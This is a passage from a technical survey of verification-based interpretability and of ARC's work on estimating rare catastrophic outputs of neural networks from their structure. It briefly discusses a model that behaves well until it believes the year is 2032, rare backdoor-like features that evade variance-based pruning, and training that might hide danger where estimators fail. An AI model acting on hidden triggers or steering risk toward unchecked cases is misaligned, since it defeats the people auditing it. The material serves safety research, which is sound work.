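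The tolerance applies only to the score of the correct class. A change of 2.0 in that score alone changes the odds of the class by a factor of about 7, and the other scores may change too, so a certified circuit can give a different answer from the network. Hadad and colleagues also tried a stricter test on MNIST, in which the correct class had to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. The verified circuits then had 12.0 neurons and the ordinary ones 5.2, and 73 percent of the ordinary ones passed, compared with 19 percent in the table. How fragile ordinary circuits appear therefore depends a great deal on what the test measures.

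### A region of ablation values

The choice of ablation values can change a circuit's score as much as the choice of inputs. Hadad and colleagues therefore call a circuit *patching-robust* if it stays within the tolerance for every set of values the missing components could take as the input varies over some region. The joint network now takes two images, a fixed one that goes to the circuit and one that varies over the region and goes through the full network to supply the missing activations.

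On MNIST, with a tolerance of 0.5 and a radius of 0.01, circuits found by zero ablation had 20.0 neurons and passed this test 58 percent of the time. Circuits found by mean ablation did about equally well. The verified circuits were smaller, at 17.0 neurons. On CIFAR-10, the verified search took 90 minutes and still kept 65.6 of the 72 filters, and the verifier timed out on 31 percent of the circuits found by zero or mean ablation.

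The verified MNIST circuits can be smaller because this kind of ablation removes very little. The replacement values come from images almost identical to the one the circuit is processing, so a missing neuron gets nearly the value it would have had. If the radius were zero, the values would be exactly right, and an empty circuit would pass. The measured circuit sizes fit this pattern, falling from 23.2 neurons at a radius of 0.05 to 11.3 at 0.005.

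An empty circuit passed once, in an experiment that varied both the image and the ablation values. Because it has no components, the circuit gives the network's output for a neighbouring image, so it passes whenever the network's own score changes by no more than the tolerance within the region. Hadad and colleagues describe this result as vacuous and left it out of their averages. The certificate was correct, but it concerned the smoothness of the network, not the circuit. Comparing each certified circuit with an empty one would show how much of its certificate also comes from the network's smoothness.

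### Smallest circuits

A certified circuit is more informative if it contains nothing unnecessary. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal" and illustrate them with a toy network. The network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs 1 when an odd number of its six components are 1. Component v₁ copies x₂, while v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁. Components v₄ and v₅ are 1 when the inputs differ, and v₆ is always 0, so the output always equals x₂.

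| Kind of circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks the circuit | v₁, v₆ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The component-by-component search can stop at a circuit like v₁, v₂, v₃, because v₂ and v₃ cancel each other and can only be removed together. The search is certain to find a subset-minimal circuit only if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that this property holds when the circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust, provided that any mixture of activations from different inputs could also come from a single input. Real networks rarely satisfy that condition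 exactly, because the activations in one layer largely determine those in the next.

Under the same condition, they can also prove how small a faithful circuit can be. A *blocking set* is a group of components whose removal leaves no faithful circuit. A faithful circuit must therefore contain at least one component from every blocking set, and the smallest collection that does so is the smallest faithful circuit. Even on the MNIST network, checking all groups of up to three neurons took thousands of verifier queries per image. Some circuits found by the ordinary search matched the resulting lower limit on size.

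Even the smallest circuit may not be unique. In the earlier example of a network with ten duplicated steps, 1,024 circuits tie for smallest. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* notes that formal methods of this kind certify behaviour but don't identify a single true circuit.

### Replacement networks in language models

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which researchers use to interpret language models. In tests on models from five families, paraphrasing a sentence often changed which features were most active. This doesn't prove the features are wrong, since the model may also process the two sentences differently. Stable features wouldn't prove that a replacement network is faithful either, since an unfaithful one could show the same harmless features for every input.

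They therefore bound the substitution error directly. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the *residual stream*, the running vector that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. The autoencoder is *δ-equivalent* to the model at layer k, on a set H of activation vectors, if

‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in H,

where ‖·‖∞ is the largest difference in any coordinate. For a transcoder, the condition compares its output with that of the MLP it replaces. As with circuits, the verifier works on a joint network that computes the difference.

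Finding the smallest valid δ exactly is too hard, so Ladner and Althoff bound it from below and above. They search H for a point with a large difference, which gives the lower bound. They then test different values of δ with the verifier, and the smallest one it can prove is the upper bound. A wide gap between the bounds means that the verifier is loose or the search missed the worst point. A high lower bound shows that the replacement network itself is inaccurate.

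For the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 1, the certified δ was below 1. The paraphrases changed the residual stream by about the same amount, so the permitted error was about as large as the effect under study. Both ends of the bracket rose in later layers, so the growth is not just an artefact of the verifier. Transcoders generally did worse than autoencoders, as expected, because they have to imitate a computation.

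Comparing δ between layers requires care because δ is in the units of the activations. GPT-2 normalizes the residual stream before each use, so if everything written to the stream were ten times larger, the predictions would be practically the same, but δ would be ten times larger. Some of δ's growth with depth could therefore reflect larger activations. Dividing δ by the typical size of the activations at each layer would remove this effect.

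The method also works on larger dictionaries. For layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, whose autoencoder has 131,072 features, the median bracket was 0.055 to 0.225 for mild paraphrases and 0.19 to 1.9 for strong ones. With strong paraphrases, the verifier could still bound the reconstruction error, but it could not determine whether each of 131,037 features would be on or off, so it gave almost no information about which features an analyst would see.

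### Retraining the autoencoder

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 6 to make it easier to verify. Their *verification-aware training* pushes a whole set of activations through the autoencoder at every step and minimizes

(1 − τ) · (reconstruction error at the centre of the set) + τ · (size of the computed output set),

with τ = 0.1. This lowered the certified δ by about 90 percent, from a median of roughly 500 to about 50. They also express the improvement as a reduction in volume by a factor of 10^779, but that is the same tenfold reduction raised to the power of 768, the number of coordinates.

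A δ of 50 is still very large for this region. In the median test sentence, every coordinate of the activation vector stays within 0.69 of the centre of the box, but the certificate only bounds the reconstruction error at 50. For a quarter of the sentences, the certified bound was above 870.

Another experiment used boxes with the same half-width in every coordinate and a retrained autoencoder for each size. The table gives the median certified δ. *Adversarial training* adds the worst points found by a search to the training data.

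| Half-width of the box | Original autoencoder | After adversarial training | After verification-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 41 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 174 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 25,600 | 18,102 |

Retraining made the certificate for the smallest box almost three times worse, probably because the retrained autoencoders reconstruct ordinary activations less accurately. None of the certificates for the largest box is useful. The paraphrase boxes gave much better values than the last row even though their widest coordinate is often wider than 0.5, presumably because most of their other coordinates are narrow.

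The retrained autoencoder was also sparser, with an average of 14 active features per input instead of 74. But sparsity at one point does not mean the features are stable nearby. Any of about 5,600 features could still switch on somewhere in the box, compared with 8,400 before retraining.

To certify the features themselves, the verifier computes the lowest and highest value each one can take in the box. A feature provably stays in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. Only 2 to 3 of the original top 20 met this condition. The retrained autoencoder has only 14 active features on average, so its top 20 must often include inactive ones. Guarantees for 2 or 3 features are hard to reconcile with the abstract's promise of an interpretation "that safety auditors can act on".

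Ladner and Althoff attribute the remaining instability largely to GPT-2, which changed its next-word prediction for 21 percent of mild paraphrases. The shape of the region probably contributes too. A box around a few dozen activation vectors contains every combination of their coordinates, and most of these correspond to no sentence. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* likewise reports that, in a small BERT model, a more structured set of perturbations could distinguish attention heads that plain balls could not.

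### From one layer to the whole model

Each of these certificates covers one word of one sentence at one layer. To obtain the set H, Ladner and Althoff ran the paraphrases through the model, recorded the activations at layer k, and drew a box around them. Pushing the paraphrases through the earlier layers with a verifier would have made the enclosure too loose. The certificate covers everything inside the box, but there is no proof that another paraphrase of the sentence would fall inside it.

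They propose joining the layers into a chain. The verifier would compute the output set of each block of the model and check that it fits inside the box for the next one. If every block passed, the certificates would together cover the whole model for all inputs in the first box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the current boxes are about five times too small for this. Enlarging them would weaken the certificates. In the experiment with uniform boxes, increasing the half-width from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the certified δ of the retrained autoencoders 190-fold. A larger box at one layer also produces a larger output set, which the next box has to contain. A tighter verifier would help. Retraining the language model would too, but the certificate would then apply to a different model.

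*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) verified a complete circuit in a heavily modified model the size of GPT-2 Small. The circuit decides whether to close a quotation with a single or a double mark. Somani trained the model with attention and activation functions that are easier to verify, then removed its layer normalization and replaced selected attention heads with short programs. Calibration adjusted only the parameters attached to those programs. The final circuit has three connections and provably chooses the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list.

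A plain run could confirm the right answer on 1,280 prompts, but the proof also covers small changes to the circuit's final activation vector. From there each token's score is a linear function with weights u, so the worst case is easy to calculate exactly. If the right mark leads by m, no change of up to ε in each coordinate can reverse the choice as long as

m > ε‖u_right − u_wrong‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values. Every prompt passed at ε = 0.01. The bound is tight because only one linear step remains after the change, so nothing can compound.

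The alterations were necessary. On a similar task with brackets, Somani tried to extract an exact circuit from the model, but the result included all 144 attention heads. In earlier experiments on a tiny model, ordinary retraining after a program was installed restored the right answers by bypassing the program. Without a check for this, the proof would have described a component that the model no longer needed. Somani states that the verified object is a constructed and calibrated artifact, not the unmodified model.

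### The precedent of certified training

Researchers working on robustness to altered images had the same difficulty a few years earlier. Their verifiers gave loose bounds for ordinary networks, so they began training networks to have tight bounds. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) popularized interval bounds for this. At each training step, the method computes the worst scores the box allows and adjusts the weights to improve them.

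Mao and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10, using regions with radii of two and eight brightness steps. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a network provably classifies correctly throughout the region.

| Training method | Accuracy, 2 steps | Tightness | Certified | Accuracy, 8 steps | Tightness | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples only | 81.2% | 0.001 | | 69.3% | 0.007 | |
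| Interval bounds as a mild penalty | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| Interval bounds on small parts of the region | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| Interval bounds on the whole region | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

Training on interval bounds made the bounds nearly exact, but accuracy fell by 18 points at the smaller radius and 27 at the larger. Mao and colleagues explain the drop in accuracy. For two linear layers, the interval bound is exact only if all paths from any given input to any given output have the same sign, so that they never cancel each other. This severely restricts what a network can compute.

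The tightest bounds did not give the best certificates, either. At two steps, the mild penalty had a tightness of only 0.033 but the highest certified accuracy in the table. *CTBENCH* (2024) found settings in which certified accuracy consistently fell as tightness rose. Current methods accept looser interval bounds during training, then use a stronger verifier to certify the trained network. For example, in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) train a network partly on interval bounds and partly to imitate a teacher that is robust in practice but hard to verify. They report the best certified accuracy so far on several benchmarks.

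Certified training makes the network that people will use less accurate. Ladner and Althoff's retraining follows the same approach but changes only the autoencoder, so the language model stays as it was and δ still measures the distance to it. The certificate therefore avoids the weakness of compression bounds that cover only a compressed proxy. The drawback is a worse explanation, because the autoencoder reconstructs ordinary activations less accurately and labels written for the old features may no longer fit the new ones.

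A low δ also doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. An autoencoder could represent each of GPT-2's 768 coordinates x with two features, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and subtract the second from the first to recover x exactly. The true δ would then be zero for every input at every layer, but the features would just be the raw coordinates that sparse autoencoders were meant to replace.

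## Estimating a network's behaviour from its structure instead of by sampling

Verifiers and compact proofs both give weak guarantees because they have to allow for worst cases that real networks almost never produce. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, looks for ways to estimate a network's behaviour by analysing its weights, without requiring proof. ARC wants these estimates to be at least as accurate as running the network on random inputs and averaging the results, for the same amount of computation.

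### What a clean test record leaves open

Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of inputs. The chance that n independent test runs show no failure is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). This drops to 5 percent when pn = ln 20, which is about 3, so n runs without a failure give an upper bound on p of about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. After a billion such runs, p could still be about three in a billion, which would mean about three failures a day for a service that handles a billion prompts a day.

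Sampling can't distinguish between very small failure rates. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when the failure rate is far below 1/n, a sample of n inputs almost always contains no failures, whether the rate is 10^(−10) or 10^(−20).

A rare failure can become common when the inputs change. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To catch this by testing, testers would have to write documents that convince the model of the date, and a capable model might notice inconsistencies. Hilton suggests randomizing the details that testers can't know, such as the president's name, so that at least some combinations are convincing. Sampling might never produce a convincing combination, but an analysis of the network might find, say,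 three neurons that each detect one detail and trigger the bad behaviour when all three fire.

### Three one-in-a-million conditions

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a similar example with numbers. A detector labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each holds on one input in a million, and we can tell from the structure of the network and the inputs that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then (10^(−6))^3 = 10^(−18).

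Finding this by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. ARC says estimating the three conditions separately would take about 3 million runs, enough to see each one about once. Measuring each to within 10 percent would take about 100 million runs, but the total would still be billions of times smaller than 10^18.

Fewer runs are enough only if the three conditions are independent, which these runs can't establish. If all three held together on one input in ten billion, the true probability would be 100 million times the estimate, but 100 million runs would probably include no such input.

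### The presumption of independence

In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of ARC set out to formalize the *presumption of independence*, a rule of thumb that mathematicians already use. They assume quantities are unrelated until someone gives a reason why they are related, and then revise the estimate.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives an example from number theory. A whole number is assigned the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The number 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so its value is −1. The task is to estimate the average of these values for the numbers up to 2^30, about a billion.

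If the values are like unrelated coin tosses, the best estimate of their average is zero. This estimate should be off by about 0.00003, which is how far the average of a billion tosses typically is from zero. An average over 10,000 randomly chosen numbers would typically be off by 0.01, and sampling would need about a billion numbers to do as well as the estimate of zero. To update the estimate after checking m numbers, the estimator adds up their values and divides by 2^30 instead of m, because under this assumption the checked values give no information about the unchecked ones.

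Mathematicians have proved that the average tends to zero as the range of numbers grows. The Riemann hypothesis implies the stronger claim that this average shrinks about as fast as an average of coin tosses would.

### Passing a distribution through the layers

For a neural network, the estimator starts with a description of the whole input distribution and works out what each layer does to it. In *covariance propagation*, the description consists of each neuron's average μ and a table Σ of covariances, which record how the neurons vary together. A linear layer with weights W changes these to

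Wμ and WΣWᵀ,

which is exact. For a ReLU, the estimator presumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, for which the new averages have a formula. An input with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, for example, gives an average output of 0.40. The estimator then treats the outputs as Gaussian too, and goes on to the next layer.

Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a − b), where a and b are each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If they are independent, a − b has variance 2 and the neuron's average output is 0.56. But if b is a copy of a, the output is always zero. An estimator that tracks only means and variances gets the second case wrong. One that also tracks covariances computes the variance of a − b as 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and correctly predicts an output of zero.

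Covariances miss some relationships as well. Let A and B be independent random signs, each +1 or −1, and let C be their product. Every pair of the three is uncorrelated, yet A × B × C is always +1. *Cumulants* can capture such relationships. First-order cumulants are the averages, and second-order cumulants are the covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure relationships among three or more quantities and are zero for a Gaussian distribution. *Cumulant propagation* tracks cumulants up to some order K.

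Interval bound propagation and cumulant propagation both work layer by layer. Interval bound propagation has to allow for errors adding up in the worst possible way, while cumulant propagation estimates how much they typically cancel. Cumulant propagation can therefore handle the structureless errors that compound in compact proofs, but its result is not a guarantee.

### The matching sampling principle

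ARC's central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that estimates made from a network's structure can always match sampling. Let M be a network with weights θ that takes a random input x and a context c, which specifies the question. The task is to estimate the average of M(c, x) over x. Sampling with 1/ε² random runs gives an average squared error of ε² times the variance of the output.

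Under the principle, every architecture has an estimator G, and every setting θ of the weights has an explanation π, such that G meets three conditions for every ε. The length of π is at most a constant multiple of the length of θ.

1. **Time.** G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. **Error.** On average over random contexts, G is at least as accurate as sampling: E_c[ (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x M(c, x))² ] ≤ ε² E_c[ Var_x M(c, x) ].
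3. **Method.** G is "mechanistic".

ARC's first attempt at the principle had no context c, so the explanation could contain the one number that G had to produce, and G could copy it. A 100-bit context allows about 10^30 possible questions, far too many for an explanation the size of the network to list the answers. The explanation therefore has to contain something that works across questions, just as a model has to do more than memorize its training labels to do well on new examples.

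The third condition has no formal definition. Loosely, a mechanistic estimator must not extrapolate from behaviour it has examined to behaviour it hasn't. Suppose the explanation gives no reason to expect an average output other than zero, and the estimator then runs the network on 100 of its 2^n possible inputs and gets 1 every time. ARC says it should estimate the average as 100/2^n, whereas a sampling estimator would answer 1. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects a short explanation of that fact to exist, but the estimator may not use the fact until it has the explanation. The same rule applies to single neurons and to anything else derived from the network. The estimator may still choose at random what to examine.

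ARC considers its researchers' shared understanding of the word good enough to guide their work. But even if two people could measure a successful algorithm's running time and error, they could still disagree about whether it confirms the conjecture.

The error condition is also weak for rare events. If a failure has probability p, the variance is about p, so with N = 1/ε² runs the condition allows a squared error of about p/N. An estimator that always returned zero would have a squared error of p², which is within the limit whenever p is below about 1/N. Matching sampling therefore provides no useful assurance about the events that motivate the programme. ARC hopes that an estimator that matched sampling on every network would have to use structure wherever it exists, and so would do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure, but this doesn't follow from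 the principle.

### Rare outputs of small transformers

Wu and Hilton tested several estimators on transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top prediction. They drew the input tokens independently from eight simple distributions, such as English words in random order, and chose target tokens for which the event had a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimator could use only 65,536 runs, too few to expect even one occurrence of the event.

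Two of the methods used *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and corrects for the change. If an input that causes the event is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution, it counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. The estimate is unbiased in principle, but the method has to find actual inputs that cause the event.

*Quadratic logit decomposition* doesn't need to find any inputs that produce the target token. It records the model's final activation vector on each of n inputs and splits it into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that matters for the target token. It then assumes the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 inputs, this gives 4.3 billion artificial activation vectors, and sorting avoids the need to check them one by one.

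Both importance sampling methods beat the decomposition, the method that relied most on the presumption of independence. The decomposition still beat a simple Gaussian fit, which was barely better than giving the same answer for every token.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that this comparison adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no suitable input. The decomposition's estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Uncorrelated parts need not be independent, and the difference matters here because language model activations have extreme values.

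Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a probability of one in a billion is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten. The method starts with activation vectors drawn from a fitted distribution. It then repeatedly keeps the vectors closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and records the share kept at each step.

When the score treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the decomposition on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates heavily, the decomposition did better because it tended to overestimate. The new method also relies on a presumption of independence in the distribution it fits to the activations. Parulekar and Liu trace some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tails of that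 distribution.

Searching for bad inputs did better in these experiments, but it can fail where a structural estimate still works. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, but anyone who knows how the function works can treat its output as random and estimate the probability of that string as 2^(−256).

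### Wide networks with random weights

Cumulant propagation has been more efficient than sampling for multilayer perceptrons with random, untrained weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use it to estimate such a network's average output over Gaussian inputs without running the network.

For a network with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, one run takes about n² operations, so sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The paper's best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², n times less, if ε is at most about 1/n. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions, and the main experiments used ReLUs.

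At a width of 256, the algorithm matched the accuracy of sampling with about 1,000 times less arithmetic for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants, though the theorem implies that it would outperform sampling again in a wide enough network. ARC's summary of the work, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, adds that the algorithm often takes longer than sampling in wall-clock time, because nobody has seriously tried to optimize the code.

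The advantage was larger for rare events. One test estimated the probability that an output neuron's value would exceed 3 in a network with four hidden layers. With about as much arithmetic as 5,695 sample runs, the algorithm's relative error stayed below 30 percent for probabilities as low as two in a million. The algorithm remained better than every alternative tested down to probabilities of about two in 100 million.

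The theorem bounds the average error over random draws of the weights, and it leaves the constants unspecified. The estimate is probably good for a wide network drawn at random. But training selects the weights, so an average over random weights doesn't apply to a trained network. Hoeffding's inequality fails on training examples for a similar reason.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues also used the estimates for training. They used gradient descent on a small network's estimated loss to train it to imitate a random network twice as wide. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may have become less reliable as the weights stopped being random.

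### Trained networks

ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network begins with random weights. The inductive step would update the explanation after each training step. This step is much harder because training can make specific high-order relationships important, like the one among the signs A, B and C. There are far too many candidates to track, so the explanation would have to specify which ones matter.

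In 2025 ARC was working on a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. It had worked out how to get the important quantities from the explanation, but only partly how to combine them into an estimate. *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind, and calls continued failure on toy examples a potential "huge red flag".

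An explanation could describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. This description would also compress the weights, so the approach resembles compression bounds. Researchers might have to build up the explanation during training, because cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its finished code beyond its inputs and outputs.

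In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who rejoined ARC as executive director in 2026, describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a neural network is not much harder than training the network, to which he gives less than even odds. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10 percent, and thinks that if the approach fails, this could well become clear within 6 to 12 months.

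### When fine detail can be ignored

One could look for conditions under which everything an explanation leaves out provably has only a small effect, instead of estimating that effect. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman et al., 2026) proposes a research agenda for this based on *renormalization*, a set of methods from physics. To describe a magnet, for instance, a physicist can replace each block of neighbouring atoms with its average, rescale the result, and repeat. In many systems, most microscopic details have less influence on the large-scale behaviour with each repetition.

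Similarly, a small sparse autoencoder may have a single feature for scientists, which a larger one splits into features for Einstein, Turing and others. Greenspan and colleagues want a method that takes a set of features, a cutoff between coarse and fine, and a behaviour with an acceptable error. It would return a smaller set of features and a bound on the influence of the rest. This requires a property they call *separation of scales*, which means that, given the coarse description, no disturbance confined to the discarded details can change the behaviour by more than ε.

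The difficulty is choosing what to discard. One suggested sign that a network treats a direction as irrelevant is that activations vary little along it. But suppose a feature has the value 10 on one input in a million and 0 otherwise. Its variance is only 0.0001, so a cutoff based on variance would probably discard it, even if it controls the output whenever it is active, as a backdoor might. The proposed guarantee covers rare and catastrophic disturbances, so it would require a bound on how much a discarded feature can affect the output, however rarely it is active.

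Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that neural networks are renormalizable in the strict sense used in physics. They expect rigorous results first in toy models and under restricted conditions. Elsewhere, they would test the property by disturbing the discarded directions and measuring the effect. If the disturbances are random and n of them prove harmless, the failure rate could again still be as high as about 3/n.

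### Estimates that nobody can check

An estimate without a proof can be badly wrong about the risk of catastrophe. If an analyst correctly identifies the three one-in-a-million conditions but misses another, one-in-a-billion route to catastrophe, the estimate of 10^(−18) is too low by a factor of a billion, and 100 million test runs would probably not reveal the error. *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that an estimator built on presumptions of independence "could have terrible performance".

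ARC replies that if a presumption of independence is badly wrong, there is a structural reason, and adding that reason to the explanation corrects the estimate. This is convincing in mathematics, where people usually discover the discrepancy first and then look for the reason. But when a failure is very rare, people may not observe a discrepancy that would prompt them to look. ARC therefore relies on finding the structure as training creates it.

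The explanation's accuracy therefore matters, but the matching sampling principle does not require the estimator to verify it. ARC considers a version that does, and says this would multiply the estimator's running time by |θ|, the length of the weights in bits. The same factor appears in the finite-class bound, because covering all 2^|θ| possible networks at a fixed margin takes a number of examples proportional to |θ|. For a network of a billion bits, verification would mean a billion times as much work, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible. ARC argues that verification is unnecessary if the procedure that produces explanations is accurate on average over the randomness of training.

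Critics can also object that an explanation as long and unreadable as the network itself explains nothing. ARC accepts that description of its explanations. It expects the structures inside neural networks to be generally too complex for people to understand fully, so it wants explanations that an algorithm can read. This is reasonable for estimating a failure rate, since the user needs only the number. But people then can't notice when an explanation has left something out, and the remaining evidence for the number is the estimator's record on events common enough to sample. In Parulekar and Liu's tests, the decomposition's errors grew as events became rarer, so a good record on common events may be weak evidence of accuracy on rare ones.

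ARC also wants to train networks to lower their estimated probability of catastrophe. Training could do this by making the network safer, or by shifting the danger to cases the estimator gets wrong. ARC's plan therefore requires an estimator that stays accurate during this training, and the results for random networks do not provide one.
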